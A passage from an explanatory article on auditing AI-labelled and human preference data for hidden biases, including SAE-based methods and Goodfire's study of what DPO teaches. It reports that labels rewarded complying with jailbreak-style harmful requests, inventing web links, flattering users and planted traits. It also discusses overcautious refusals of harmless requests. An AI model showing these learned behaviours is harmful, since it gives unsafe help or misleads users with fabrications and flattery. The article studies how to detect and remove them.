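With 100 features, the thresholds start at 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.0300, and no later value meets its threshold, the procedure reports three features. Bonferroni's correction would report only the first.

Ravuru and Srivastava add a second safeguard by splitting the data. A pattern must pass the corrected test on one part and be significant again on the other. They also hide the labels from the language model that proposes the patterns, so it cannot tailor the patterns to them. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed both tests. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the labels there may follow no surface pattern, or may follow one that their candidates could not express. Having too few pairs could also produce this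 result.

### When the detector makes mistakes

All these tests depend on a detector that decides which answers have the feature. Its sensitivity is the share of answers with the feature that it flags, and its specificity is the share of answers without the feature that it correctly leaves alone. If both are known, the auditor can correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

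If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of answers, the true rate is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 14.3%. For a rare feature, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.85, the true rate would be 7.7%.

When the detector is equally accurate on chosen and rejected answers, its mistakes make a preference look weaker than it is. If 20% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones have the feature, the detector in the example flags 24% and 17%, so the measured difference is 7 points instead of 10.

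A detector that is less accurate on one group of answers than the other is worse than one that is equally inaccurate on both, because it can create a difference where there is none. For example, a word search is more likely to produce a false match in a longer answer. If 10% of both chosen and rejected answers have the feature, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both but a specificity of 0.90 on chosen answers and 0.95 on rejected ones, it flags 17% of chosen answers and 12.5% of rejected ones.

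Zamaraeva and colleagues had this problem when they compared papers from 2019 and 2026. They searched for contrasts of the form "X, not Y", and 38% of the matches were correct in the older papers compared with 94% in the newer ones, partly because the older text came from PDF files. The raw counts rose fourfold, but the rise was about tenfold after correcting for the wrong matches.

The label can also influence a model used as a detector. The instructions that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for detecting lists, jargon and vagueness with GPT-4o include which answer was chosen and which was rejected. If GPT-4o associated chosen answers with less vagueness, that could have affected its judgments. The detector should be given one answer at a time, without its label.

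To estimate a detector's accuracy, someone has to read a random sample of both the answers it flagged and those it did not, without seeing the labels. They then have to calculate error rates separately for chosen and rejected answers. Reading only the flagged answers is quicker, but it cannot show how many cases the detector missed.

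## How can an audit find biases that nobody thought to test for?

OpenAI checked for the word "goblin" only because a researcher had happened to notice it. To find a bias that nobody has noticed, an auditor has to get candidate features from the dataset itself. A language model can read preference pairs and suggest reasons for the labels, or a sparse autoencoder can pick out how paired answers tend to differ. Researchers developed both methods mainly on human-labelled data. Both can also be applied to AI labels, but then the model used in the audit may share the biases of the model that produced the labels.

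### Asking a language model for the rules

In Constitutional AI, an AI judge labels answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this around. They start with the labels and look for the list of at most n principles that best lets a language model reproduce them. Their algorithm has five steps:

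1. Propose: a language model reads one pair at a time, with its label, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. Cluster: an embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, and the algorithm groups principles whose numbers are similar.
3. Sample: the algorithm keeps one random principle from each group.
4. Test: a language model applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
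5. Filter: the algorithm compares the votes with the labels and drops principles that are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

The last two steps, testing and filtering, matter most because a language model can suggest a plausible reason for almost any label. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, reconstruction got worse on every dataset. However, the filter also drops any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs by default, which is risky for an audit because it would discard a rule about a rare topic such as goblins.

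The researchers tested whether the method can recover known rules by planting some in the data. In one dataset of 30 pairs, the labels favored cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry, and the constitutions often came close to these rules. In a harder test, they reversed the human labels in a set of AlpacaEval pairs and derived a constitution from 65 of them. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with the constitution and 27% without it. GPT-3.5, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance, so the method needs a model that can follow principles that conflict with its usual judgments.

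Findeis and colleagues then used the first four steps to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 human-labelled pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. A rule favouring numbered lists predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval labels to which it applied and 62% of those in Chatbot Arena. A rule favouring neutrality over information was right 58% of the time in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena.

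### Relevance, kappa and strength

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, turned the voting step into a toolkit for comparing datasets. An AI annotator decides which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, such as politeness, or that neither does. The toolkit comes with a hand-made list of traits and can also generate new ones with Inverse Constitutional AI. It reports three measures:

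- relevance = the share of pairs in which the annotator picks one answer over the other
- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
- strength = κ × relevance.

κ is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels. Because the toolkit shuffles the answers, chance agreement is ½, so κ is 2p − 1, where p is the share of relevant pairs won by the answer with more of the trait. If the labels contain no ties, strength is the share of all pairs that this answer wins minus the share it loses, which is also how Inverse Constitutional AI ranks its principles. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, where lists won 56.5% of the 23% of pairs that differed, κ is 0.13 and strength is 0.03.

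These are some of the results for 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena:

| The answer… | Relevance | κ | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| includes inappropriate language | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Findeis and colleagues use inappropriate language as an example of why strength is useful, since the trait hardly affects the dataset as a whole. An auditor looking for unexpected biases may see the same example as a reason not to rely on strength alone. The answer with inappropriate language won about 85% of the pairs that differed on this trait, and a relevance of 0.01 means roughly 50 to 150 such pairs here, enough to rule out chance. Yet sorting by strength puts the trait near the bottom of the list. It is safer to sort by κ as well, after setting a minimum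 number of relevant pairs.

### A list of principles is not yet a rule

Suppose a constitution favours accuracy, brevity and politeness, and one answer is more accurate while the other is shorter and more polite. The second answer wins by majority vote, but the first wins if accuracy takes priority. The constitution doesn't specify how to combine the three principles, so the result depends on the language model that applies it.

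Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same 30 or so principles, a language model and a simple majority vote, using six language models and three datasets. The two methods chose the same answer in only 73.4% of pairs. The language model matched 64.5% of the original labels and the majority vote 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the language model was adding a decision policy of its own. However, some of the gap is probably due to overfitting, because they had selected the principles to make the majority vote work well on the training pairs, where it matched 69.5% of labels.

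The gap narrowed because weak principles were dropped early and borderline ones were rewritten using examples of where each had succeeded and failed. The two ways of applying the principles then agreed on 78.4% of pairs and were almost equally accurate.

The wording of a principle is also open to interpretation. When two models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair, they voted for the same answer about 72% of the time. One model run twice gave the same vote about 80% of the time, so most of the disagreement between models may be ordinary inconsistency between runs.

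This criticism is less serious for auditing a dataset than for replacing a judge with a constitution. The auditor can skip the combined verdict and enter each principle's votes in a regression, whose coefficients show how the principles combine. The result still depends on which model cast the votes, so the audit should name that model. Clifford and colleagues also suggest examining pairs whose reconstructed label changes with the method or the model, because the principles probably miss something about those pairs.

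### Finding the differences with a sparse autoencoder

A language model that proposes principles one pair at a time may miss a pattern visible only across many pairs. Movva and colleagues instead get their candidates from the whole dataset at once, without using the labels.

An embedding model first turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a description of how the two differ, but no single number in it means anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses the difference as a few features:

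z = keep the largest few of [ encoder · (embedding of A − embedding of B) ]

reconstructed difference = decoder · z

The encoder and decoder are tables of weights, and training adjusts them so that the reconstruction comes as close as possible to the original difference. Movva and colleagues allow 32 features in total and, on average, four non-zero ones per pair. With so few available, each feature has to stand for a difference that recurs across the dataset, such as one answer using emojis. The sign shows which answer has more of it. (Another kind of audit takes its features from the internal activity of the model that will train on the data.)

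GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what the answers have in common. To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and scores each one +1, −1 or 0 according to which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if its fidelity, the correlation between these scores and the feature's values, is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when they replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, an older way of summarizing data.

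The threshold is low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 passes, and the average fidelity was 0.33. A feature's name is therefore a hint about what to look for in the pairs, and Movva and colleagues advise using it that way.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature z relates to the label, with the difference in word count ℓ as a control:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

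The reported result is the average change in A's predicted win rate when A rather than B has the feature, with the difference in length between them held constant.

### What the answers vary in and what the labels reward

Because only the regression uses the labels, an auditor can run the earlier steps on unlabelled answers to see which preferences a dataset can measure. If the answers do not differ in the ways that matter, the developer can generate new ones before paying for labels.

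The regression shows which preferences the labels express, but not why. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Judging from the pairs, annotators seem to have rejected these answers for being off the point. When a user asked what to wear to a formal event, for instance, one answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since the annotators leaned towards the political centre and left. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

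The method analyzes only the answers, so it could show, for example, that answers agreeing with the user tend to win, but not whether the user was right. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

An SAE with 32 features can also miss rare biases, because it will mostly capture common differences. Nearly all the features Movva and colleagues list occur in at least 2% of pairs. Using 128 features on Community Alignment raised the number of distinct, nameable features from 24 to 72, so an auditor who can tolerate some repetition among them should probably use more than 32.

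### How much do the named features explain?

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and a reward model trained on the same labels predicted which of two responses won. They used AUC, the chance that a predictor gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that response B won. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five human-labelled datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

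The average hides large differences between datasets. On Chatbot Arena the features came close to the reward model (0.700 against 0.716), but on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data they scored only 0.587 against 0.789. The audit's features miss most of what predicts those labels, so finding no bias in that dataset would be little evidence that it had none.

The features also partly match the reasons annotators gave. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model compared the annotator's written explanation with the four active features. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The test checks only whether the feature and the explanation concern the same subject, so the absence of AI as a topic counted as a match even when the annotator had enjoyed the discussion of AI.

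The SAE found more features that predicted the labels than Inverse Constitutional AI did. Among the top ten from each method on each of five datasets, 43 of the SAE's 50 were significant, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50. When both sets were included in one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each method had found something the other had missed. Inverse Constitutional AI's principles tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and none of them captured Chatbot Arena users' preference for unsafe answers.

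### Flipping 1,000 labels

The largest effect the sparse autoencoder (SAE) found in Chatbot Arena was that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users almost always chose the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). Performance on the other parts changed by no more than the margin of error.

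This shows that a discovered feature can identify which labels to change, though 46.2% is still a poor score. The users presumably meant their votes, so swapping them was a decision about what a model should learn. A developer who makes the same change should also check that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests. If the labels come from an AI judge, the developer could instead change the judge's instructions and have it compare those pairs again.

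### What the labels in Tülu 3 reward

The appendix to the same paper covers one dataset with AI labels, the preference data for the Tülu 3 models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt on the same criteria as in UltraFeedback: helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) explains. Nineteen features had reliable names, and 15 of them predicted the label. These are some of the 19:

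| The answer… | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| is coherent and fluent | +43 | 10% |
| directly answers the prompt | +41 | 7% |
| is structured and instructional | +27 | 23% |
| fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| has no humour or playfulness | −12 | 12% |
| has no markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| refers to itself as an AI | −20 | 10% |
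| is short and minimal | −34 | 42% |

The top two are signs of quality, and mostly show that some generators wrote poor answers. The penalty for short answers is more suspicious, because it remains after controlling for length. But the control assumes a linear effect, treating an increase from 10 words to 110 like one from 500 to 600, so it may not remove all of the ordinary length effect. Short answers may also have left things out.

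The bias in the fourth row may come from the judge's instructions. None of GPT-4o's four criteria concerns harm, and an answer that complies can easily score higher than a refusal on helpfulness and instruction-following. If that is the cause, a different judge with the same instructions might show the same bias. Many of the requests may also have only looked like violations, making the refusals overcautious. Reading a few dozen of the pairs would help to decide between these explanations.

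Two features not in the table show how misleading the names can be. Imaginative narrative prose lowered the win rate by 4 points, and the absence of imaginative storytelling lowered it by 12. Both effects can be real if they apply to different prompts, such as requests for stories and requests for facts, but the SAE's input doesn't include the prompt.

### Can an AI model audit an AI judge?

An AI model that helps with an audit is likely to share some of the judge's preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash label 27,734 pairs from three human-labelled datasets. The models agreed with one another about 82% of the time and with people about 70%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar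 to their own.

Inverse Constitutional AI's final check is the step most weakened when the auditor's model shares the judge's preferences. Such a model will reproduce most of the labels without a constitution, so a constitution that names the bias will score about the same as one that misses it. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that labels close to a model's own preferences are hard to test this way. The votes for individual principles are still informative, because each one concerns a stated trait and not which answer is better.

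Those votes can be biased too. Suppose that neither answer in a pair is more formal, but the annotator must still choose one and picks the answer it rates as better 60% of the time. If it agrees with an AI judge about quality in 82% of pairs, the answer it called more formal will win 56.4% of the judge's labels, a κ of 0.13. If it agrees with human labelers in 70% of pairs, κ will be 0.08. The audit would report that AI judges favor formality more than people do, although formality affected neither set of labels.

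The paper's comparison of its AI annotator with a person suggests that this risk varies by trait. One of the paper's authors judged ten traits on 100 pairs from Chatbot Arena without seeing the AI votes. The annotator used for the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the same answer as the author 86% of the time on average when both considered a trait relevant. Agreement was 90% for verbosity but 61% for factual correctness, not far above chance. The 61% figure probably rests on 30 pairs or fewer, but the toolkit's finding that Chatbot Arena rewards factual correctness still needs other evidence. The annotator also tended to call an answer more correct when it was longer, better structured and more confident, and Findeis and colleagues accept that its own biases may have exaggerated this link.

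With that in mind, their comparison of human and AI labels is still useful. It covers 10,000 conversations from MultiPref, each labelled by two experts, two other people and GPT-4 Turbo. These are the strengths for four traits:

| The answer… | Experts | Other people | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
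| uses more formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo follows simpler rules than people do, but random errors in the experts' labels would produce much the same pattern. Swapping a random 10% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels would reduce every strength by a fifth, close to the experts' figures for verbosity, structure and conciseness. The experts' figure for formality is lower by more than a third, so formality is the best candidate for a real difference, unless the annotator's own preferences explain it.

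### What the SAE finds in AI judges' labels

The SAE method relies less on an AI model's judgment because no language model chooses the features. Wedgwood and colleagues applied it to their three judges' labels and found a difference from human preferences that few people would have thought to test for. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people slightly preferred the opposite. Compared with people, the judges were also less favourable to answers about personal growth and resilience as opposed to emotions and empathy.

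However, language models still named the features, and the study dropped the 14 of 32 whose names failed the check. This step would discard any bias that the naming model cannot describe. An auditor can avoid this by running the regression on all 32 features and reading the pairs behind any strong feature without a valid name.

Together, the 32 features predicted the three judges' labels with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66. A network trained on the labels, which also received the prompts as input, reached 0.81 to 0.84. Few of that network's features could be described in words. AI labels are thus quite predictable, but this method leaves most of the reasons unidentified.

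One of the study's results could be due to accidentally reversed labels and needs checking before anyone relies on it. On legal and academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1's choices matched users' votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the labels would raise the agreement to about 70%, which is what the judges achieved on the other data. The paper instead interprets the low agreement as a real difference in preferences. It reports, for example, that GPT-5.1 tends to reject answers that point to outside resources, while Reddit users favor them.

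### Testing what the audit has found

A discovered feature is only a correlation, and its name is one model's guess, so an auditor should test it by showing the original judge counterfactual pairs that differ only in that feature. This also guards against bias in the auditor, because if the auditor only imagined that the feature explains the judge's preferences, changing it should not affect the judge's choices.

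Two recent methods combine discovery with a test of this kind. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs, then filters them with counterfactual pairs. Six general patterns remained, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions instead of preference data. A language model suggested possible biases, and the researchers kept those that significantly affected the decisions but did not appear in the stated reasoning. They found effects of factors such as Spanish fluency and formal writing, as well as known biases such as gender and race. If AI judges behave similarly, reading the explanations stored with a dataset will not reveal every bias.

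Counterfactual tests catch false alarms but not biases that the search missed. To estimate how many it misses, a developer can plant several biases in a copy of the dataset, as Findeis and colleagues did with cats and lemon ice cream, and give the copy to an auditor who doesn't know what they are. The planted biases should vary in how many pairs they affect. An audit that finds a rule covering 10% of pairs may still miss one covering 0.1%, and Zhang and colleagues showed in their experiment with lists that even that small a share can bias a reward model.

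## Can a model's internal features predict what it will learn from a dataset?

An audit based on text embeddings, like Movva and colleagues', describes how the answers in a dataset differ, but not which differences a particular model will learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to find out by running the pairs through the model before preference training. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's internal activity and look for features that are more active on the chosen answers than on the rejected ones. They predict that training will make those features more active in the model's own writing.

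The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building the method into a product called Silico. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 a month per user, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the research to potential customers and in places claims more than the paper supports.

### Why a reward can be treated as a sum

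As in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy, training at the theoretical optimum multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales. In logarithms, with π₀ for the probability before training and π for the probability after, this is

log π = log π₀ + r / β + a constant for the prompt

Now suppose that a good answer has to meet several criteria, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the probabilities that it meets each one. If the criteria are statistically independent, the probability that it meets all of them is the product c₁ · c₂ · … With the logarithm of that probability as the reward, the product becomes a sum:

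r = log c₁ + log c₂ + …

Each concept then contributes separately to what the model learns, and a developer can cancel a concept's contribution by subtracting its term. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being accurate and an 80% chance of being well formatted, and another has chances of 60% and 20%. The gap in reward is log(0.9 / 0.6) + log(0.8 / 0.2), or 0.41 + 1.39, so the first answer should win 86% of the time. Without the formatting term, the gap is 0.41, so it should win 60% of the time.

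The subtraction works cleanly only if the concepts are independent. If careful answers tend to be well formatted, the formatting score partly measures care, and subtracting it also removes some of the reward for care. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence and attribute most of their failures to this assumption.

### From internal activity to a ranked list

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions but had had no preference training. The dataset was Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, with 259,922 pairs. The SAE has about 65,000 features, of which about 128 are active on a typical token. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which layer of the model it reads and which texts it learned from, so anyone repeating the work would have to ask.) The analysis has five steps:

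1. Group the features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 feature clusters, and features that fitted none of them dropped out.
2. Group the pairs by which feature clusters are active in the two answers combined. This gave 512 data clusters with a median of about 400 pairs each.
3. Score every pair on every feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the cluster.
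4. Compare the average score inside each data cluster with the average outside it.
5. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, keep the combinations whose sign agrees, and rank them by the smaller of the two effects.

The second step does not use information about which answer won, which keeps the test from being circular. If the researchers had grouped pairs by whether the rejected answer was the refusal, they would inevitably have found groups that penalize refusals.

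For the fourth step they use a two-sample test:

Δ = average inside − average outside

z = Δ / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores in each group and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the average score for refusal features is −0.20 among 400 pairs with jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) and −0.02 among the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. Then Δ is −0.18, its standard error is 0.02 and z is −9. The labels therefore penalize refusals much more in the jailbreak cluster than elsewhere.

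This comparison cannot reveal a bias that is equally strong in every data cluster. If bold text wins by the same margin in all of them, Δ is zero in each. An auditor should also look at each feature cluster's overall lean towards chosen or rejected answers, which Goodfire's public viewer for Dolci displays.

The check on two halves removes only half of the combinations with no real effect, because two random signs agree half the time. The 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters form up to 417,000 combinations, so many with no real effect could still pass. Ranking by effect size moves most of these down the list, but a data cluster can have as few as 25 pairs, and groups that small sometimes produce large effects by chance. The viewer's guide says the z-values are inflated and recommends using them only for ranking.

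A second version of the method first selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a group of features, then tests whether the chosen answers in those pairs differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. This can distinguish a preference for refusing dangerous requests from a preference for refusing harmless requests for advice. In both versions, a language model suggests a name for each cluster and a person reads examples.

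### What the R² of 0.9 compares

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama model on Dolci with DPO. They had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after training and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. They compared that change with the difference between chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. The R² was 0.9 across feature clusters and 0.58 for the predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt.

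The 0.9 therefore measures how well the method predicts feature activity in one model, trained on one dataset, on prompts from that dataset. It is not the share of behaviours that the method predicts correctly. If it is a squared correlation, as the paper's wording suggests, it also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, because predictions that were all ten times too large would get the same score.

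A high figure is also less surprising because DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so on similar prompts the model's writing should become more like the chosen answers. A simpler predictor, such as the difference in word counts or text embeddings, might also have done well. Goodfire argues that its features have an advantage over embeddings and over asking a language model to read the dataset, but the validation doesn't compare them with either method.

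The method also compares the two answers only with each other, not with what the model would have written. When both answers comply with a dangerous request and the chosen one is less dangerous, the comparison indicates a preference for safety. But if the model would have refused the request, training on that pair might make it less safe.

### What training on Dolci and Tulu 3 changed

The clearest finding is that training on Dolci weakened refusals, as the analysis had predicted. Some prompts in Dolci present a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. In one prompt, the user casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. Across a set of safety tests, the Llama model gave harmful answers 15.7% of the time before DPO and 21.7% after.

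The rate also rose in two Olmo models trained on Dolci. It rose most, from 7.4% to 19.7%, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Tulu 3 preference data. This fits what Movva and colleagues found in the Tulu 3 labels, where fulfilling a request that violates content guidelines made an answer more likely to be preferred. Their method predicted the labels, while Goodfire's used different SAEs and predicted the trained model's behavior, so the agreement between them is good evidence that the problem is real.

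Some of the change was an improvement. After DPO, the models refused fewer requests that only looked dangerous. On one test of such requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied 89% of the time before DPO and 99% after.

The version that starts from prompts found narrower problems. When users asked for resources on a sensitive subject, such as the stigma of unemployment, the chosen answers often included web links and the rejected ones did not. Before DPO, the Llama model's answers to 100 such prompts contained 37 links that did not work. After DPO, they contained 412. The researchers counted a link as invented if an automated request to the address failed. The count may be a little high because some real sites block such requests, but nearly all the links the researchers checked by hand were invented. The links in the chosen answers could reflect an AI judge's preference, but they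 could also come from the large model that wrote every chosen answer in part of Dolci, which had its own habit of adding links.

Another cluster contained physics questions whose chosen answers opened by praising the user. After DPO, the model gave more praise when physics prompts were filled with nonsense equations, and its average rating rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale. Its average score on 15 general sycophancy tests barely changed, and Goodfire concludes that the increase was confined to pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions. That is hard to know without testing pseudo-profound questions on other subjects. The two examples printed from Dolci are also sincere questions, about photons and the double-slit experiment.

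An average of 15 tests can also hide a rise in one of them. One of the 15 challenges the model's answer by asking whether it is sure. Under similar pressure, Blank and colleagues' model, trained on part of the same data, abandoned correct answers more often.

The strangest cluster consists of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers contain the scene, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. Few auditors would think to test for this in advance, so it supports searching a dataset cluster by cluster. Training raised the average rating for the genre's typical content only modestly, from 3.26 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, so the model was already writing much of it before DPO. The data for the earlier fine-tuning stage contained a considerably larger cluster of such stories.

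### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the data to see whether they could keep a model from learning them. They took about 5% of the prompts in Dolci and had GPT-4.1-mini write a new pair of answers for each, 13,680 pairs in all. The chosen answer showed a trait, such as formality, overconfidence or constant talk of goblins (a reference to OpenAI's incident), and the rejected answer was neutral.

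They also rewrote 87,000 answers in the data used to fine-tune the model before DPO. Without this step, DPO could teach a new trait only with settings that damaged the model's other abilities. Shapira and colleagues' condition probably explains why, since preference training can't amplify something the starting model never writes.

After training on the altered data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to test questions mostly about logic, mathematics and science. Every fix the researchers tried sharply reduced these mentions. Most also worked for the other traits, but filtering out individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

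Goodfire's announcement presents this as proof that the method can both find and remove a planted problem, but the paper describes only the removal. The researchers already knew the trait, so they had GPT-4.1-mini write answers with and without it and used the difference in the model's internal activity to locate it. An auditor who didn't know about the goblins could not have done this. No one has tested whether the SAE search would have found them. Finding them would also be much easier than finding the clusters in the real data, because the trait was planted in 5% of the data, while many of those clusters make up about 0.1%.

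### Four ways to keep a model from learning a concept

The fixes all try to account for the unwanted concept in some other way during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it:

- Filtering removes the pairs, or the individual words, in which the concept explains the preference.
- Reward shaping adds a term for the concept to the training loss.
- Steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the concept during training, and stops afterwards.
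- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the concept during training, and leaves it out afterwards.

The last two work in the same way. If the prompt asks for emojis, the model is already likely to produce the emojis in the chosen answer, so training doesn't have to make them likely for every prompt.

Reward shaping changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( m + λ · (s(chosen) − s(rejected)) )

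where m is the usual difference in DPO scores, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Each pair pulls on the model in proportion to 1 − σ(…). At the start m is zero, so an ordinary pair pulls with a strength of 0.5. If the chosen answer has more of the unwanted concept and the extra term is 2, the strength falls to 0.12. With a term of −2 it rises to 0.88, which is how the same formula can amplify a concept. The term weakens the whole pair, including any good reason for preferring the chosen answer, so it acts much like a gentler form of filtering.

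Bhalla and colleagues first compared the four methods on formatting, targeting bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time. Filtering individual words and reward shaping did best at returning formatting to its level before DPO without much loss of accuracy. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, as expected if the concepts are not independent. Fixes based on SAE features were more selective but removed less. The researchers suggest that the SAE splits a concept like bold text into several narrower features, so using only one of them leaves the rest untouched.

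They then tried to restore refusals. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the share of harmful answers on the safety tests and the second is the share of harmless requests the model answered:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7% / 89% | 12.0% / 90% | 9.0% / 90% | 7.4% / 88% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% / 99% | 13.2% / 98% | 14.3% / 100% | 19.7% / 98% |
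| DPO without 5% of the pairs | 15.6% / 96% | 5.8% / 93% | 5.1% / 98% | 5.0% / 94% |
| DPO with steering | 5.9% / 82% | 9.4% / 92% | 11.6% / 100% | 17.9% / 98% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% / 84% | 1.4% / 80% | 3.4% / 96% | 0.3% / 86% |

Bhalla and colleagues wanted models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and they conclude that only reward shaping achieved both fairly consistently. Their results support filtering at least as strongly. Three of the four models refused harmless requests more often after reward shaping than before DPO. With filtering, all four answered more harmless requests than before DPO, none gave more harmful answers, and accuracy on general tests stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, the researchers used these same tests to pick the best of several settings, so those results are somewhat optimistic. The pattern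 is similar for the larger models, on which they tried only one or two settings per method.

To build the filter, the researchers located refusals by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, without using the SAE. They then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. Searching the text for refusals might have picked out many of the same pairs, but they did not report trying it.

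Steering the chosen answers had little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that training counteracted the steering, because the same steering had less effect on the finished models. When they steered the rejected answers instead, harmful answers fell from 17.9% to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting had worked on the planted traits, but it did not consistently improve refusals, so they left it out.

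### The narrow behaviours that remained

The fixes did much less for the behaviours tied to particular prompts. All these results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last two columns show the best result for each method:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | With filtering | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links, 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for nonsense physics, seven-point scale | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |
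| Fan-fiction content, seven-point scale | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | not reported |
| Names a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

Reward shaping undid about 44% of the increase in praise, but with 100 prompts that could be chance. Its only statistically reliable effect was on invented links, where it undid just 15% of the increase.

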